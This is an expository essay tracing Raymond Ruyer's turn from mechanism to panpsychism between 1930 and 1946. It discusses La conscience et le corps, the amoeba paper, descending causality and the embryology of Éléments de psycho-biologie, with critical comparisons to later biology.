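# Raymond Ruyer's turn from mechanism in La conscience et le corps and Éléments de psycho-biologie

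## Ruyer's early mechanism and his first doubts, 1930–1936

Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) was a French philosopher of nature who taught for most of his career at the University of Nancy, in his native Lorraine. His twenty-two books cover subjects including embryology, animal behaviour, physics, cybernetics and the theory of values. He is best known for opposing mechanism, by which he meant the view that everything consists of parts outside one another that act only on their neighbours, "de proche en proche" (from one to the next), like cogs in a clock.

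Ruyer began as a mechanist. Carbou, in *La critique sociale de Raymond Ruyer*, describes the doctoral thesis of 1930 as a strict mechanism that Ruyer soon found too narrow and later disowned. Fruteau de Laclos (2017), in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, remarks that readers who already know the mature books are astonished by the thesis's mechanism. Ruyer's position changed slowly, and much of the change came from his work within mechanism. Berger (2017) calls the early position a "pan-mechanism" and argues that this work led Ruyer to his mature panpsychism, the view that mind or something like it belongs to all basic constituents of nature.

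### Being as structure

In the 370-page *Esquisse d'une philosophie de la structure* ("Sketch of a Philosophy of Structure"), Ruyer (1930) argued that being is spatio-temporal structure and nothing else, as he put it in a 1963 self-portrait quoted by Carbou. Structure here means the arrangement of parts in space and time, as an outside observer can describe it. A tree, in Ruyer's example, is only a system of curvatures and torsions of space-time. On this view, a complete description of the arrangement leaves no underlying substance for a philosopher to discover.

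This left little for metaphysics to do. According to Gagnon (2016), in *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle*, Ruyer thought at the time of his thesis that metaphysical questions interest only human beings, and that people would stop asking them once science had revealed the structure of things. Gagnon prefers "physicalism" to "materialism" for this position, since Ruyer took form, rather than matter, to be the basic reality. He also compares it with *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), in which the Australian-born philosopher Samuel Alexander argued that everything is made of space-time. Unlike Alexander, Ruyer did not hold that new qualities, such as mind, emerge as matter grows more complex.

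The new element came from Einstein. Classical mechanics begins with separate pieces in three-dimensional space and treats time separately. General relativity treats inertia and gravitation as one phenomenon and joins space and time in a single four-dimensional continuum. Its elements are events, each with a place and a date, and a body's history is a line of events called its world-line. A falling stone follows its world-line without needing a force to pull it through space. Followers of the philosopher Henri Bergson complained that physicists had once again turned time into space. Fruteau de Laclos points out that readers as different as Alfred North Whitehead and Émile Meyerson saw the reply, which is that the theory makes space temporal just as much as it makes time spatial.

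Ruyer took the resulting whole to be a "form" of a kind that classical mechanics lacked. The parts of a machine exist before they are assembled, whereas events in the continuum are already linked. He therefore wanted to reform mechanism in the light of relativity and saw no reason to abandon it. He later judged that world-lines, too, link events only to their neighbours. Physics partly supports this later view, because Einstein's equations relate curvature to matter at each point.

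Two of the leading interpreters of science in France drew another lesson from relativity. Léon Brunschvicg, an idealist who had taught Ruyer at the École normale supérieure, held that the mind invents the forms used in physics and that there is no "thing in itself" behind the phenomena they order. Meyerson, a philosopher of science who called himself a realist, agreed that reason supplies the forms but doubted that nature ever fully fits them. He called whatever does not fit "the irrational". In 1930 Ruyer seems to have presented Meyerson as closer to Brunschvicg than he was, as though Meyerson thought that relativity abolished the material world. Fruteau de Laclos adds that Ruyer knew the difference between them perfectly well.

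Ruyer objected that Brunschvicg and Meyerson both began inside the mind and then asked how to get from there to the world. Anyone who begins there will either conclude, with Brunschvicg, that the mind only ever deals with itself, or remain unsure, like Meyerson, whether the mind has reached the world. For Ruyer, the form is the real thing itself, and the mind is one more structured item in the world, which receives its form from other things.

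I do not want to be unfair to Meyerson on Ruyer's behalf: this changes the starting point more than it refutes anyone.

Meyerson could reply that physicists have replaced their forms more than once, usually because the old ones did not fit nature. Ruyer half concedes the point when he describes scientific knowledge as a structural correspondence that is "always perfectible". His advantage is that he treats the mind as already part of the world, so he does not have to explain how the two connect.

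Ruyer then had to explain what such a mind is. When someone looks at a tree, the cortex takes on a pattern of modulations that matches the tree's layout roughly as a map matches a coastline. In his 1930 view, this inner replica is the conscious representation. Gagnon reports that Ruyer meant forms, in the strict geometrical and mechanical sense, to account for every mental state, including mystical and religious ones. On this view, if engineers cannot build a conscious automaton, the only reason is that they do not yet understand some of the brain's linkages.

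It is hard to see why an arrangement that matches the layout of the tree should be an experience. A photograph also matches that layout, and nobody supposes that the photograph sees the tree. More linkages would make the match richer, but it would still be a relation between two arrangements.

### Turning materialism over

Ruyer kept to the programme at first. La Deleuziana's *Bibliografia di e su Raymond Ruyer* lists two articles of 1932 whose titles present knowledge as a "physical fact" and a "cosmic fact", descriptions that still fit the thesis. The turn came in 1933 with "Ce qui est vivant et ce qui est mort dans le matérialisme" ("What is living and what is dead in materialism"). From that year, according to Vaillant in *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, Ruyer opposed idealism, the dualism that cuts mind off from nature, and a materialism that confuses the structure observers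 find in the world with the world's own reality.

Ruyer called this operation "turning materialism over". A structural description records what an observer can pick out, such as distances, sequences, and which part moves which. It can record all of this and still leave out what the thing is, independently of any observer. For almost everything in the universe, we have only the description. Our own experience is the exception, because there we are the thing described. The materialist's account is therefore correct as a description, but it is a mistake to take it for the thing itself. According to Vaillant, Ruyer thought so many scientists make this mistake because their work requires them to treat things as objects, and they take this working attitude for a metaphysics.

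Ruyer put this most sharply in a 1934 article on whether sensations are in our heads. He wrote that subjectivity is "only another name" for being, not a feature that anyone can or should construct. In the same passage, which Gagnon quotes, he called classical materialism exactly as absurd as the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God. In Ruyer's view, the materialist likewise starts with an abstraction, the structural description, and hopes to get a felt reality out of it by adding more description.

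This answers the photograph problem by rejecting the assumption that an arrangement in the brain has to acquire an inner side. On this view, everything real already has one, and the arrangement is how it looks from outside. But if "subjective" only means "existing", calling a stone subjective adds nothing to saying that the stone exists. If it means more than that, Ruyer needs a reason to apply it beyond creatures like us.

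He gave a reason of sorts in 1935, in "Le versant réel du fonctionnement" ("The real side of functioning"), where he spoke of a "great natural way of philosophy". Berger, in *Ruyer et la nature humaine*, explains that philosophers in this tradition treat the psychological as a sample from which to think about the rest of reality. Vaillant names Schopenhauer and Bergson as Ruyer's predecessors on this path. The sample is valuable because we know it other than by observing it from outside, but it is a single sample, taken from a human brain, which is about the most elaborate object known. Ruyer's monism gives him some justification for generalising from it, since a mind made of the same reality as everything else is unlikely to be a complete exception. This doesn't settle how much of the mind one may generalise, and in the mid-1930s he generalised a great deal. Vaillant notes that his view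 then gave a subjectivity to elephants and sycamores but also to sticks and bricks, and that he soon had to retreat from this.

Vaillant compares the position with Bertrand Russell's neutral monism, on which mental and physical things differ only in their arrangement and context, not in any intrinsic property. This formula comes from a 1913 manuscript in which Russell set out the theory in order to criticise it; he adopted the theory some years later. The closer parallel is probably *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where Russell argued that physics gives us knowledge of structure but leaves the intrinsic character of things unknown, except in the case of our own percepts. Ruyer shares this view, but by 1934 he was calling the basic stuff of things subjectivity, whereas Russell held that it was neither mental nor physical.

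Ruyer still kept much of his materialism. He accepted scientific descriptions as they stood and added no soul or vital force to them. He continued to place sensations in the head, against the "neo-realists", who held that when we see a star, our consciousness is where the star is. But the star may have gone out long ago, and its light must reach organised living tissue before anyone sees it. As Gagnon reads him, Ruyer also still believed that an automaton reproducing every linkage of a living brain would be conscious. Its builder would only have organised a piece of reality that already had subjectivity, not created that subjectivity.

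In another article of 1935, Ruyer accepted metaphysics on similar terms. He allowed a metaphysics "of transposition", which converts knowledge of how things appear into knowledge of what they are, but rejected any metaphysics "of construction", which explains the universe by means of a second one. In his 1963 self-portrait, which Carbou cites, he recalled that in about 1934 he sensed that a philosophy of life was possible on this basis, one that would avoid both vitalism and mechanistic materialism. The articles support this recollection, although he recorded it nearly thirty years later.

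### Films run backwards

Ruyer's last important text of these years, "Le sens du temps" ("The direction of time", Recherches philosophiques, 1935), opens with some reversed films. A painter strokes his canvas, the colour returns to the brush, and he ends up facing a blank surface. A customer walks backwards into a café, fills an empty glass from his mouth and leaves thirsty. Many physicists of the day took the growth of entropy, roughly of disorder, as the mark of time's direction. Entropy falls in the films, which raises the question of whether time itself has reversed.

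Ruyer thinks not, and he finds two assumptions behind the opposite answer. The first is that the past is wholly unreal. The second is that memory is material and consists of engrams, lasting physical changes in the brain that store what happened. If the second were true, the painter in the reversed film would begin the scene with memories of work he had not yet done, because chance had put his brain cells in the right positions. He would then lose those memories as the paint disappeared.

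Against this Ruyer observes that a memory almost always covers a sequence, a melody of sounds, movements or sights that has a direction, rather than a single instant. To test whether a brain could still hold the whole melody at one instant, as a projector holds the whole film, he considers a vibrating metal strip. Its vibration seems to reduce to timeless facts about the strip, such as its length and elasticity. But elasticity must itself be explained by atomic processes, which have frequencies of their own and are not the vibrations of still smaller strips. Leaving elasticity unexplained repeats the mistake of the ancient atomists, who explained solid bodies by atoms with hooks without asking what made the hooks solid. Physics therefore has no instantaneous model of time, and Ruyer concludes that psychologists should stop looking for a "cerebral model" of memory. There is every reason to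 believe, he writes, that memory underlies biological organisation and not the other way round.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. If time is irreducible in fundamental physics, no one can derive the passage of time from a static arrangement, but a particular tune could still have a static record. The pitch of the strip depends on its length, whatever atoms turn out to be. In Ruyer's own example of the projector, a fixed strip of images and a moving mechanism together produce a sequence, which is all a defender of engrams needs. Ruyer says he is not undertaking a full discussion of the materialist theory of memory, and the essay should not count as one.

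His remarks on causation bear more directly on his own earlier mechanism. In Recherches philosophiques he defines orthodox materialism as the doctrine that only elements are real and forms are not. In such a world, he argues, any order is like the profile of Napoleon that people think they see in a rock, because the pieces happen to lie that way and nothing holds them together. He also criticises the idea of a perfect machine. A frictionless wheel that returned exactly to its starting state would give no ground for calling the two moments different, so its time would be circular. Real systems do not run like this, because their linkages work only by deforming, and a cause is a cause only in irreversible time. In 1930 Ruyer had added form to the old mechanism to improve it, but five years later he was criticising materialism for denying that forms are real.

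According to Fruteau de Laclos, Ruyer first suspected in the same years that life has a "virtual depth", something beyond what is actually present and spread out in space. The essay on time fits that dating, though in it Ruyer does not yet place memory outside space and time, as he would in 1946. He bases his claim that memory comes before organisation on the physics of the strip and on the agreement of Bergson, Whitehead and the neurologist Constantin von Monakow that even the simplest life involves a kind of psychological time. He cites no experiment on an embryo or an animal.

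## La conscience et le corps and the articles that followed, 1937–1939

Four years after he first inverted materialism, Ruyer (1937) used the same inversion to answer the mind–body problem in *La conscience et le corps* ("Consciousness and the Body"), a book of 141 small pages. In his view, mind and brain are one thing, so nobody has to explain how they connect. A surgeon who opens a skull observes this thing as tissue. The patient is that tissue, and for the patient it consists of sights, sounds and worries. Ruyer writes that the soul is the form "in itself" of what an observer sees as the body (p. 101).

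Vaillant describes this as a dualism of knowledge within a monism of being. Ruyer adds that the problem of soul and body is only the problem of how real form relates to visible structure (1950 reprint, quoted in Sauvagnargues 2025, *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg*). If so, the problem arises for anything with a visible structure, not only for human beings.

The identity also ruled out the ways in which two nineteenth-century French mathematicians, Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant and Joseph Boussinesq, had tried to explain how the will could move the body without adding energy to it. Pulling a trigger releases far more energy than it uses, and Saint-Venant thought that the energy needed to pull it might shrink to nothing. Boussinesq pointed to equations of motion that have more than one solution at certain points, where something other than a force might determine the path. According to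 Gagnon, Ruyer rejected such schemes in 1937. No one ever observes the mind setting off a movement in this way, and in Ruyer's view there is no separate mind to do so.

Ruyer also changed his vocabulary in the book. In his thesis, "form" and "structure" had meant much the same thing. He now used "structure" for what scientists obtain by taking instantaneous cuts through a thing, and "form" for the organisation the thing really has.

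### The visual field

Ruyer holds that a sensation is present to itself all at once, without anyone looking at it. A camera or an eye has to stand back from a table to take in the whole of it. If someone inside then had to look at the picture that the eye and nerves deliver, this inner viewer would have to stand back from it too. He would then have a picture of his own, which would need another viewer, and so on without end. People do see tables, so the series has to stop somewhere, and Ruyer stops it at the sensation itself.

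Ruyer analyses visual sensation on pages 52 to 69 of the 1937 book and returns to it in a chapter of *Néo-finalisme* in 1952. As Fruteau de Laclos explains it, the mind extends exactly as far as what enters the visual field, and there is no extra, spiritual dimension from which it looks down on the three dimensions of space. A person can later reflect on what he is seeing and so form a kind of viewpoint on the field, but the field can exist without it. Ruyer calls a field like this an "absolute surface" or a "domain of survey". The French word for survey, *survol*, means flying over, which misleadingly suggests an observer looking down from above. Ruyer adds "absolute" to rule out such an observer, because the whole surveys itself from no distance. In the 1952 version, which ODI Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher* quotes in English, he writes that he is "simultaneously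 in all the locations" of his visual field.

The regress proves that if anyone is ever aware of a whole, some awareness of a whole must occur without a separate viewer. The inner-viewer model therefore fails, but several philosophers who rejected it have replaced it with very different accounts. Jean-Paul Sartre, in essays written in Berlin in 1933–1934, also refused to make consciousness an inner chamber where the mind inspects its pictures. He concluded that someone who sees a tree is out there with the tree, and he left the brain out of his account. Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), mocked the inner viewer as the audience of a "Cartesian theatre" and concluded that the brain contains many processes, each dealing with part of the scene, and no point where everything comes together. On Dennett's account, the table seems present all at once because any detail is available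 as soon as someone looks for it. Some facts about vision favour this account. Sharp sight covers a patch about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and people often miss large changes in a photograph if a blank screen briefly interrupts it.

Ruyer could answer that a seeming is already a whole. If the table seems to be there all at once, then a unified seeming exists, and processes that act only on their neighbours have not explained it. This is a serious reply that appeals to many people who reject panpsychism, but it needs the further premise that no set of neighbour-to-neighbour processes could ever amount to such a seeming. That premise rests on Ruyer's description of what seeing is like, not on the regress, and Dennett declines to take such descriptions at face value.

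The location of the field raises a further difficulty. Ruyer still put sensations in the head. Gagnon draws out the consequence that space itself does the knowing, which reverses Descartes, for whom the thinking thing had no extension. But the left half of a scene reaches the right side of the brain and the right half reaches the left, with a measurable gap between them that the person looking doesn't see. Ruyer has to say that the separation belongs to the outside description and not to the thing itself, although he also relied on that description to place the field in the head. It isn't obvious what entitles him to keep the location and drop the separation. Gagnon notes that he ends up insisting on the local and the non-local together, and cites the philosopher Renaud Barbaras, who thinks Ruyer forces together a phenomenological perspective, which trusts experience to reveal what exists,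 and an objective one, which takes over the results of science. In Gagnon's judgement, Ruyer has put mind into the cosmos without really making consciousness material.

### True forms and aggregates

According to Fruteau de Laclos, by the time Ruyer finished the book he had discovered that every consciousness is a structure and that every structure is a consciousness. The first claim follows from the identity of mind and brain, but the second is its converse and needs an argument.

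Part of the argument is the older one that treats our own experience as a sample. The visual field adds some content to the word "subjectivity", which in 1934 had risked meaning no more than "existence". In another passage from the reprint that Sauvagnargues quotes, Ruyer now writes that subjectivity is "without subject", contrary to its etymology, and belongs to any absolute form. It expresses the fact that something extended is more than a collection of points, so to be subjective is to be extended and yet one. Calling something subjective in this sense means much more than that it exists, and allows for things that are not subjective.

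Ruyer's later slogan for this step, in *Néo-finalisme*, is that everything real possesses itself, since otherwise nobody would possess it. A mechanist can accept that perhaps nobody possesses a pebble, without concluding that the pebble possesses itself. The slogan persuades only readers who already agree that a whole must be present to something in order to be a whole, and the example of the visual field makes this plausible only for visual fields.

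Ruyer distinguished two kinds of consciousness, because readers who equate consciousness with reflection would find his claim absurd. Secondary consciousness is the perception and reflection of animals with brains, which is nearly everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Primary consciousness is the activity by which a being forms and maintains itself, and a tree or a bacterium has it as fully as a person does. It involves no thoughts about anything. ODI Philosophy reports that Ruyer much later compared it to the state of a craftsman absorbed in his work and aware of nothing else.

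The dates of these terms matter because commentators often explain the early book in the language of the later ones. "Domain of survey", "absolute surface" and "true form" all appear in the 1937 book, as does "unconscious subjectivities", which Ruyer soon renamed "auto-subjectivities". It is safer to keep "primary" and "secondary" as labels for the psycho-biology of the 1940s. *Penser l'esprit et le vivant avec Raymond Ruyer* (Samrakandi, 2017), a thesis largely about the 1946 book, uses "primary psychism" and "secondary psychism" as headings for that book's doctrine.

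Ruyer's claim that every structure is a consciousness implied that bricks and sticks are conscious. In reply, he restricted the claim to structures that hold themselves together. A brick has its shape because someone pressed clay into a mould, and if it breaks, neither half restores what was lost. It is therefore an aggregate, like a mountain or a machine (machines would occupy him after the war). Particles, atoms, molecules, cells and organisms are true forms, and Vaillant adds that Ruyer was willing to include even colonies. The brick's atoms still have their own subjectivity, but the brick as a whole has none. Ruyer already distinguished true beings from mere heaps in 1937, and he restated the distinction on the first four pages of *Éléments de psycho-biologie* in 1946 as one between individuals and crowds.

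The contrast has two sources. Sauvagnargues traces it to Leibniz, who distinguished monads, his simple and indivisible substances, from aggregates such as a heap of sand. Leibniz's monads had no size, however, while Ruyer's true forms occupy space. The other source is quantum physics. The laws of classical physics describe the average behavior of large numbers of things, as the temperature of a gas depends on the motions of its molecules, but Ruyer thought quantum physics described the individuals themselves. In his best example, from 1952, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a water molecule share electrons that belong to no single atom, so they do not lie side by side like bricks in a wall.

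The division between true forms and crowds marks a real difference between a bacterium and a sandpile, but each available test for it misclassifies some cases in between. If shared electrons make a true form, then a diamond is a single true form, because all its atoms share electrons with their neighbours, and so is each quartz grain in a brick. If a true form is anything that restores its shape after a disturbance, a stretched drop of water qualifies by becoming round again, although it is a crowd of molecules. If a crowd is anything that obeys statistical laws, the brain may be one too, since a nerve impulse depends on the average movement of enormous numbers of ions.

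Ruyer considers both the cortex and each of its cells true forms, which also raises the question of how one large subjectivity can contain many small ones. Philosophers now call this the combination problem. It may partly explain why Sauvagnargues calls the notion of a "domain" problematic and thinks that Ruyer ties each domain to the unity of an agent whose individuality he never makes clear.

All these difficulties arose because Ruyer knew only one true form from within and had to judge every other candidate by outward signs, which by his own account gave only structure. He needed a sign that an observer could recognise in a creature with no brain, and in 1938 he looked for one among single-celled animals.

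### The amoeba

"Le paradoxe de l'amibe et la psychologie" ("The paradox of the amoeba and psychology"), published in the *Journal de psychologie*, takes its paradox from the English novelist Samuel Butler, who also wrote speculative books on evolution and habit. Butler observed that specialised organs and senses dwindle as one goes down from man to the amoeba, but that organisation dwindles faster than mind. The amoeba therefore has more mind in proportion to its body than a man does.

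Biologists had disagreed about such creatures since the turn of the century. The physiologist Jacques Loeb hoped to explain their movements as direct physical and chemical responses, much as a plant bends towards light. The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings watched them for long periods and thought their behaviour was too varied for that explanation. Vaillant reports that Ruyer was impressed by Jennings's studies, in which the animals pursued prey, put out pseudopods (temporary limbs of flowing cell matter) shaped to catch it, and responded to irritants in several ways.

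Jennings's best-known case is *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself by its narrow end. Jennings directed a stream of carmine powder at its mouth. At first the animal bent aside. When the powder kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia and drove the grains away. Next it contracted into its tube, came out after a while, and contracted again. Finally it broke loose and swam off. The stimulus had stayed the same throughout, so the change in behavior must have come from the state of the animal.

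For decades this sequence was doubted because an attempt to repeat it in 1967 failed, apparently because it used a different species. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues at Harvard Medical School repeated it with the right species and with plastic beads in place of carmine. Individual cells varied and often left out a step, but across many trials the milder responses tended to come before contraction, and contraction before detachment. Once a cell had contracted, whether it contracted again or left was about as predictable as a coin toss.

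Jennings was right about the behaviour, and Ruyer was right to rely on him. An animal can act as a unit, and change its response when the first one fails, without a brain or even a nerve. But Jennings thought observation could not decide whether such an animal has anything like experience. A mechanist can also explain the sequence of responses by supposing that chemical switches in the cell trip at different levels of irritation. *Stentor* fits this explanation rather well, because it has a fixed shape and permanent structures, including contractile fibres and a ring of cilia.

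The amoeba suits Ruyer better. It makes its limbs, called pseudopods, as it needs them and then dissolves them, so it has no ready-made limbs to set in motion. Bergson had already called the amoeba vaguely conscious because it can change its shape at will. Cell biologists have since explained much of how it changes shape. Receptors on the side nearest the food set off chains of chemical reactions, protein filaments assemble there and push the membrane outwards, and other signals restrain the rest of the cell. Each step acts on its neighbours. Ruyer can still ask why the steps add up to the pursuit of food, but he can no longer say that nobody knows how a pseudopod could form without a mind.

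Ruyer gave Butler's proportion a definite sense only in 1964, in a book on animals and symbols that *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe* (Claparède-Petitpierre, 2023) discusses at length. He writes in that book that a protozoan is more conscious than a man in that it is conscious throughout, whereas a man's bone and fat cells have sunk into passive service and only parts of his brain keep the old freedom. He grants that human consciousness is far superior in another sense, because it has a detailed world in front of it. "More mind" thus refers to how much of the body takes part, not to how much the animal knows or feels.

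### The house and its stones

On 26 November 1938 Ruyer presented these ideas to the Société française de philosophie in a lecture, "Le 'psychologique' et le 'vital'". He divided phenomena into a psychological field and a physical one, and put atoms and particles in the psychological field along with the other true forms. Life had hardly any field of its own. Ruyer described it as "a sort of colonisation", the imperfect domination of physical phenomena by a "psychoid" field, and Fruteau de Laclos pictures it as a wedge of the psychological driven into the physical. By 1951 Ruyer had reversed the order, putting the vital first and treating the psychic as growing out of it.

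Something in the picture of 1938 is right. A skeleton carries weight by the same laws as scaffolding, and an organism plainly contains much that it merely uses. But a field that colonises matter sounds a lot like the soul working the body from outside, which Ruyer had dismissed the year before. He had an answer available. The physical phenomena are themselves crowds of small true forms, so that one true form dominates others of its own kind and no ghost enters the machine. That would still leave him to explain what domination is. (For Sauvagnargues, the trouble with the word is political as well: she thinks Ruyer's philosophy hardens into "a colonial praise of domination".)

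"Causalité ascendante et causalité descendante dans les sciences biologiques", a two-part article Ruyer published in the *Revue philosophique* early in 1939, uses a house to explain two kinds of causality. The house has its shape because someone had a form and a purpose in view and placed the stones accordingly, not because the stones acted on one another. This is descending causality, from the form to the parts. Once in place, the stones press and settle, and in time they may push a wall out of line. This is ascending causality, from the parts back to the form. Both are at work in any house, so an account of the loads alone would not explain why it has a kitchen.

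Ruyer's opponent here was the Belgian philosopher Eugène Dupréel, whom he greatly respected. Dupréel held that order can arise by "consolidation", in which outside circumstances first keep the parts in place and the parts gradually come to hold one another. Ruyer denied that a form could arise this way. Fruteau de Laclos remarks that Ruyer was also arguing against his own earlier view, since Dupréel wanted to derive a psychological field from what is actually present in space, much as the younger Ruyer had.

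Ruyer is obviously right about houses. But a house is an aggregate by his own definition, and its form came from a builder, who has a brain. The article is about biology, and an embryo has no builder. Dupréel could have pointed to a natural stone arch, which nobody designed and which stands because everything that was going to fall has fallen. Ruyer could fairly reply that the arch is an aggregate too, but then neither example shows the direction of causation in a living thing. Ruyer's other comparison, to a melody, comes a little closer. The notes follow a theme that governs them all and that no single note contains, and a player who loses his place can often use the theme to find it again. But the theme still needs a player, or at least somebody who remembers it.

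If a form can direct parts that do not yet exist, it must in some way exist before them. In 1939 Ruyer did not know how to express this. He still held that anything that exists, including a form, must have a definable structure. Yet he wrote that everything happens "as if" there were a world of forms behind the actual one. He found the idea awkward, since he could not see why such forms, "if they had all the room elsewhere", should try to enter a world with room for so few of them.

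## Embryo, brain, memory and instinct in Éléments de psycho-biologie, 1940–1946

While he was a prisoner of war, Ruyer worked out where such forms might exist. The German army captured him in 1940 and held him for about five years in Oflag XVII-A, a camp for French officers at Edelbach in Austria. The prisoners ran a university there, and Vaillant reports that its lectures ranged from the novelist Maurice Barrès to mimicry in sea creatures and the vulcanisation of rubber. Étienne Wolff, an embryologist from Strasbourg, was a driving force behind it, although Progressive Geographies' *Étienne Wolff and the biology of monsters* (2025) notes that he had to stay in the background because he was Jewish. Wolff studied how malformed embryos arise, often by producing them in the laboratory. In the camp, with no laboratory and few books, he wrote two works on embryology largely from memory.

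Ruyer attended the camp's biology courses and wrote three books. He called one *Le psychisme et la vie* ("Mind and Life"), but his publisher changed the title to *Éléments de psycho-biologie* (1946). Another, a treatise on metaphysics, became *Néo-finalisme* in 1952. Their shared origin helps explain why readers easily conflate the two books.

Historians disagree about how much Ruyer owed to Wolff. Isabel Gabel, whose view Progressive Geographies reports, considers their conversations fundamental to the 1946 book. She argues that Ruyer could give time its full place in his philosophy only after Wolff had taught him embryology. Fruteau de Laclos warns against inferring influence from Ruyer's presence at the courses. He finds the turn nearly complete by 1939 and thinks the lessons only finished convincing Ruyer. The dates support his view of the direction of Ruyer's thought, since Ruyer was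 already writing about time and memory in 1935 and about descending causality in 1939. By 1946, however, Ruyer had dropped his demand that every form have a definable structure, and he was arguing from sea urchins and newts instead of a house. Wolff probably contributed to both changes.

### The embryo

In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of a two-cell sea-urchin embryo. Each cell developed into a complete larva, smaller than usual. If each had already been set to form half a body, it would have developed into half a larva.

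Ruyer describes two further experiments on page 73 of the 1946 book, in a passage that Samrakandi quotes. Driesch squeezed a sixteen-cell embryo between glass plates, which rearranged its cells from three layers into two and thoroughly disturbed their order. It still developed normally. The Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius cut one sixteen-cell embryo across the middle and another from pole to pole, then joined the upper half of the first to a side half of the second. The joined halves also developed into a normal embryo, although several cells had to form organs they would never otherwise have formed.

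Hans Spemann, who won the Nobel Prize in 1935, did similar work on newts. He exchanged small pieces between young embryos of a dark species and a pale one, so that he could follow each graft by its colour. Tissue that would have become skin turned into nervous system when he moved it to where the nervous system forms, and vice versa. If he made the exchange later, the graft formed the organ of its old position in the wrong place. In 1924 Spemann and Hilde Mangold took a piece from the upper edge of the opening through which cells fold into the embryo and grafted it onto the belly side of another newt embryo. It started a second embryo there, built largely from the host's own cells.

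Embryologists call tissue that starts an organ in this way an inducer. Ruyer was most interested in what happens when the inducer comes from another kind of animal (p. 80). Newt larvae have thin filaments near the mouth, called balancers, that they use to hold on to things. Frog tadpoles have suckers instead, and axolotls have neither. An inducer from the mouth region of an axolotl, grafted onto a newt embryo, makes the newt grow two extra balancers from its own tissue. In exchanges between newts and frogs, newt tissue makes only balancers and frog tissue makes only suckers, whichever animal supplies the inducer. In *There Is No Subconscious*, a late essay published after his death, Ruyer compares the graft to telling a child to recite a poem, which starts the recitation but depends on the child knowing the poem.

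In 1946 Ruyer starts from the fact that the inducer contributes nothing of the species' design, and that an ordinary chemical can sometimes replace it. The receiving tissue belongs to a species, but until the inducer acts it can become skin, nerve or mouth. So neither explains the finished organ. He thinks adding them together doesn't explain it either, because "being nervous tissue" is not a missing piece that fits alongside "being a frog". Together, at the right moment, they form a "constellation" that evokes something else, the real source of the organ. He calls this source a theme, the word he had used in 1939 for what governs the notes of a melody.

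Themes belong to what Ruyer calls the potential, which governs the whole succession of an organism's structures and so cannot be one of them. He imagines people who see only a flat plane, and to whom a bubble appears as a circle that grows and then shrinks (p. 14). They would search the plane in vain for the reason the circle changes size. Ruyer thinks biologists make the same mistake when they try to explain an embryo by its state at each instant. For him, structure is only "the spatial symptom" of deeper connecting forces (p. 5, quoted by Sauvagnargues).

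Driesch had also concluded that no machine could do what his embryos did, and he credited each organism with an "entelechy", a non-material agent that directs its growth. Ruyer rejected such agents and mocked a follower of Driesch who needed one entelechy for the vertebrate, another for the mammal and another for the primate, all living together in one animal (pp. 148–149). Ruyer thought the vertebrate theme was present in a dog in much the same way that habits of grammar, politeness and tact are present together when someone writes a routine letter. We don't think of each of those habits as a separate agent.

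The experiments were sound, and they refuted the idea that each part of a young embryo is already a part of the adult. It doesn't follow that a theme outside space is at work. The buttons of a jukebox contain no music, and the machine can play any of its records, yet together they are enough to produce a particular song. Ruyer would answer that someone has already put the records in the jukebox, whereas an egg contains no ready-made organs. He calls this the problem of the "narrow passage": a whole organism has to pass through a single cell, which in his view cannot materially hold so much structure (p. 56), and most of his case depends on this claim.

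### What biologists have learned since

Ruyer published *Éléments de psycho-biologie* seven years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Reynolds and Roffe, in *Captivated by life*, point out that he took up the newer genetics only later, and critically. Biologists can now explain how an egg develops into an adult without containing a miniature or drawing of one. The egg carries genes and a store of molecules from the mother. Nearly every cell in the embryo inherits the same genes, but which of them are active depends on the cell's history and on signals from its neighbours. As cells divide and move, they acquire new neighbours, whose signals switch other genes on or off. In this way, a fairly short set of rules can produce a far more complicated body.

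In 1969 the British biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells obtain "positional information" from chemical signals. If a substance spreads from one end of a tissue, its concentration falls with distance, and cells can respond differently at different concentrations. The response depends on the cell's genes. This accounts very well for Ruyer's best example, because newts and frogs can share a signal while newt cells respond to it by forming balancers and frog cells by forming suckers.

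In the 1990s, biologists identified some of the signals behind Spemann's grafts. His inducing tissue releases proteins, including noggin and chordin, that block another protein, BMP. The outer layer of the embryo becomes skin where BMP acts and nervous tissue where it is blocked. In newts, this layer is already close to becoming nervous tissue, which probably explains why so many ordinary chemicals could trigger the change.

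Even an embryo's ability to restore its proportions after a cut now has a partial explanation of this kind. In 2005 Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis found that opposite sides of a frog embryo release similar signals under opposite controls, so that when the signal drops, the far side makes more of it. Hörstadius himself had found that the upper half of a sea-urchin embryo, left alone, becomes little more than a hollow ball with cilia. It needs signals from cells at the lower pole, and the side half he attached to it contained some of these cells.

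Vaillant (2017), in *Enjeux métaphysiques de la morphogenèse*, tests Ruyer's arguments against this newer biology. He examines the factors besides genes that an embryo needs, how development is coordinated on several scales at once, and how the whole organism influences its genome. He concludes that the philosophical questions about the origin of form persist and that Ruyer's approach helps to make sense of them. The first point seems fair. Ruyer was right that no part of the egg is a plan of the adult, and a modern biologist would agree that genes alone cannot build an organism. But the other factors, such as maternal molecules, mechanical tension and the electrical state of cells, are all in space and act on what is next to them.

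As with the amoeba, a defender can still ask why all these local steps add up to a working animal. Biologists usually answer that natural selection kept the sets of rules that did so and eliminated the others. Ruyer never accepted this answer, and some contemporary researchers are also dissatisfied with it. Michael Levin, an American biologist who studies regeneration, proposed in 2025 that bodies and minds draw on patterns from a "Platonic space" outside physics. This idea closely resembles Ruyer's potential, but Levin's best-known experiments count against the need for either. A brief disturbance of the electrical connections between a flatworm's cells can make it regrow with two heads. Its descendants may go on doing so with unchanged DNA, because the disturbance has left a lasting physical change in the worm's tissue.

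### The brain as an embryo

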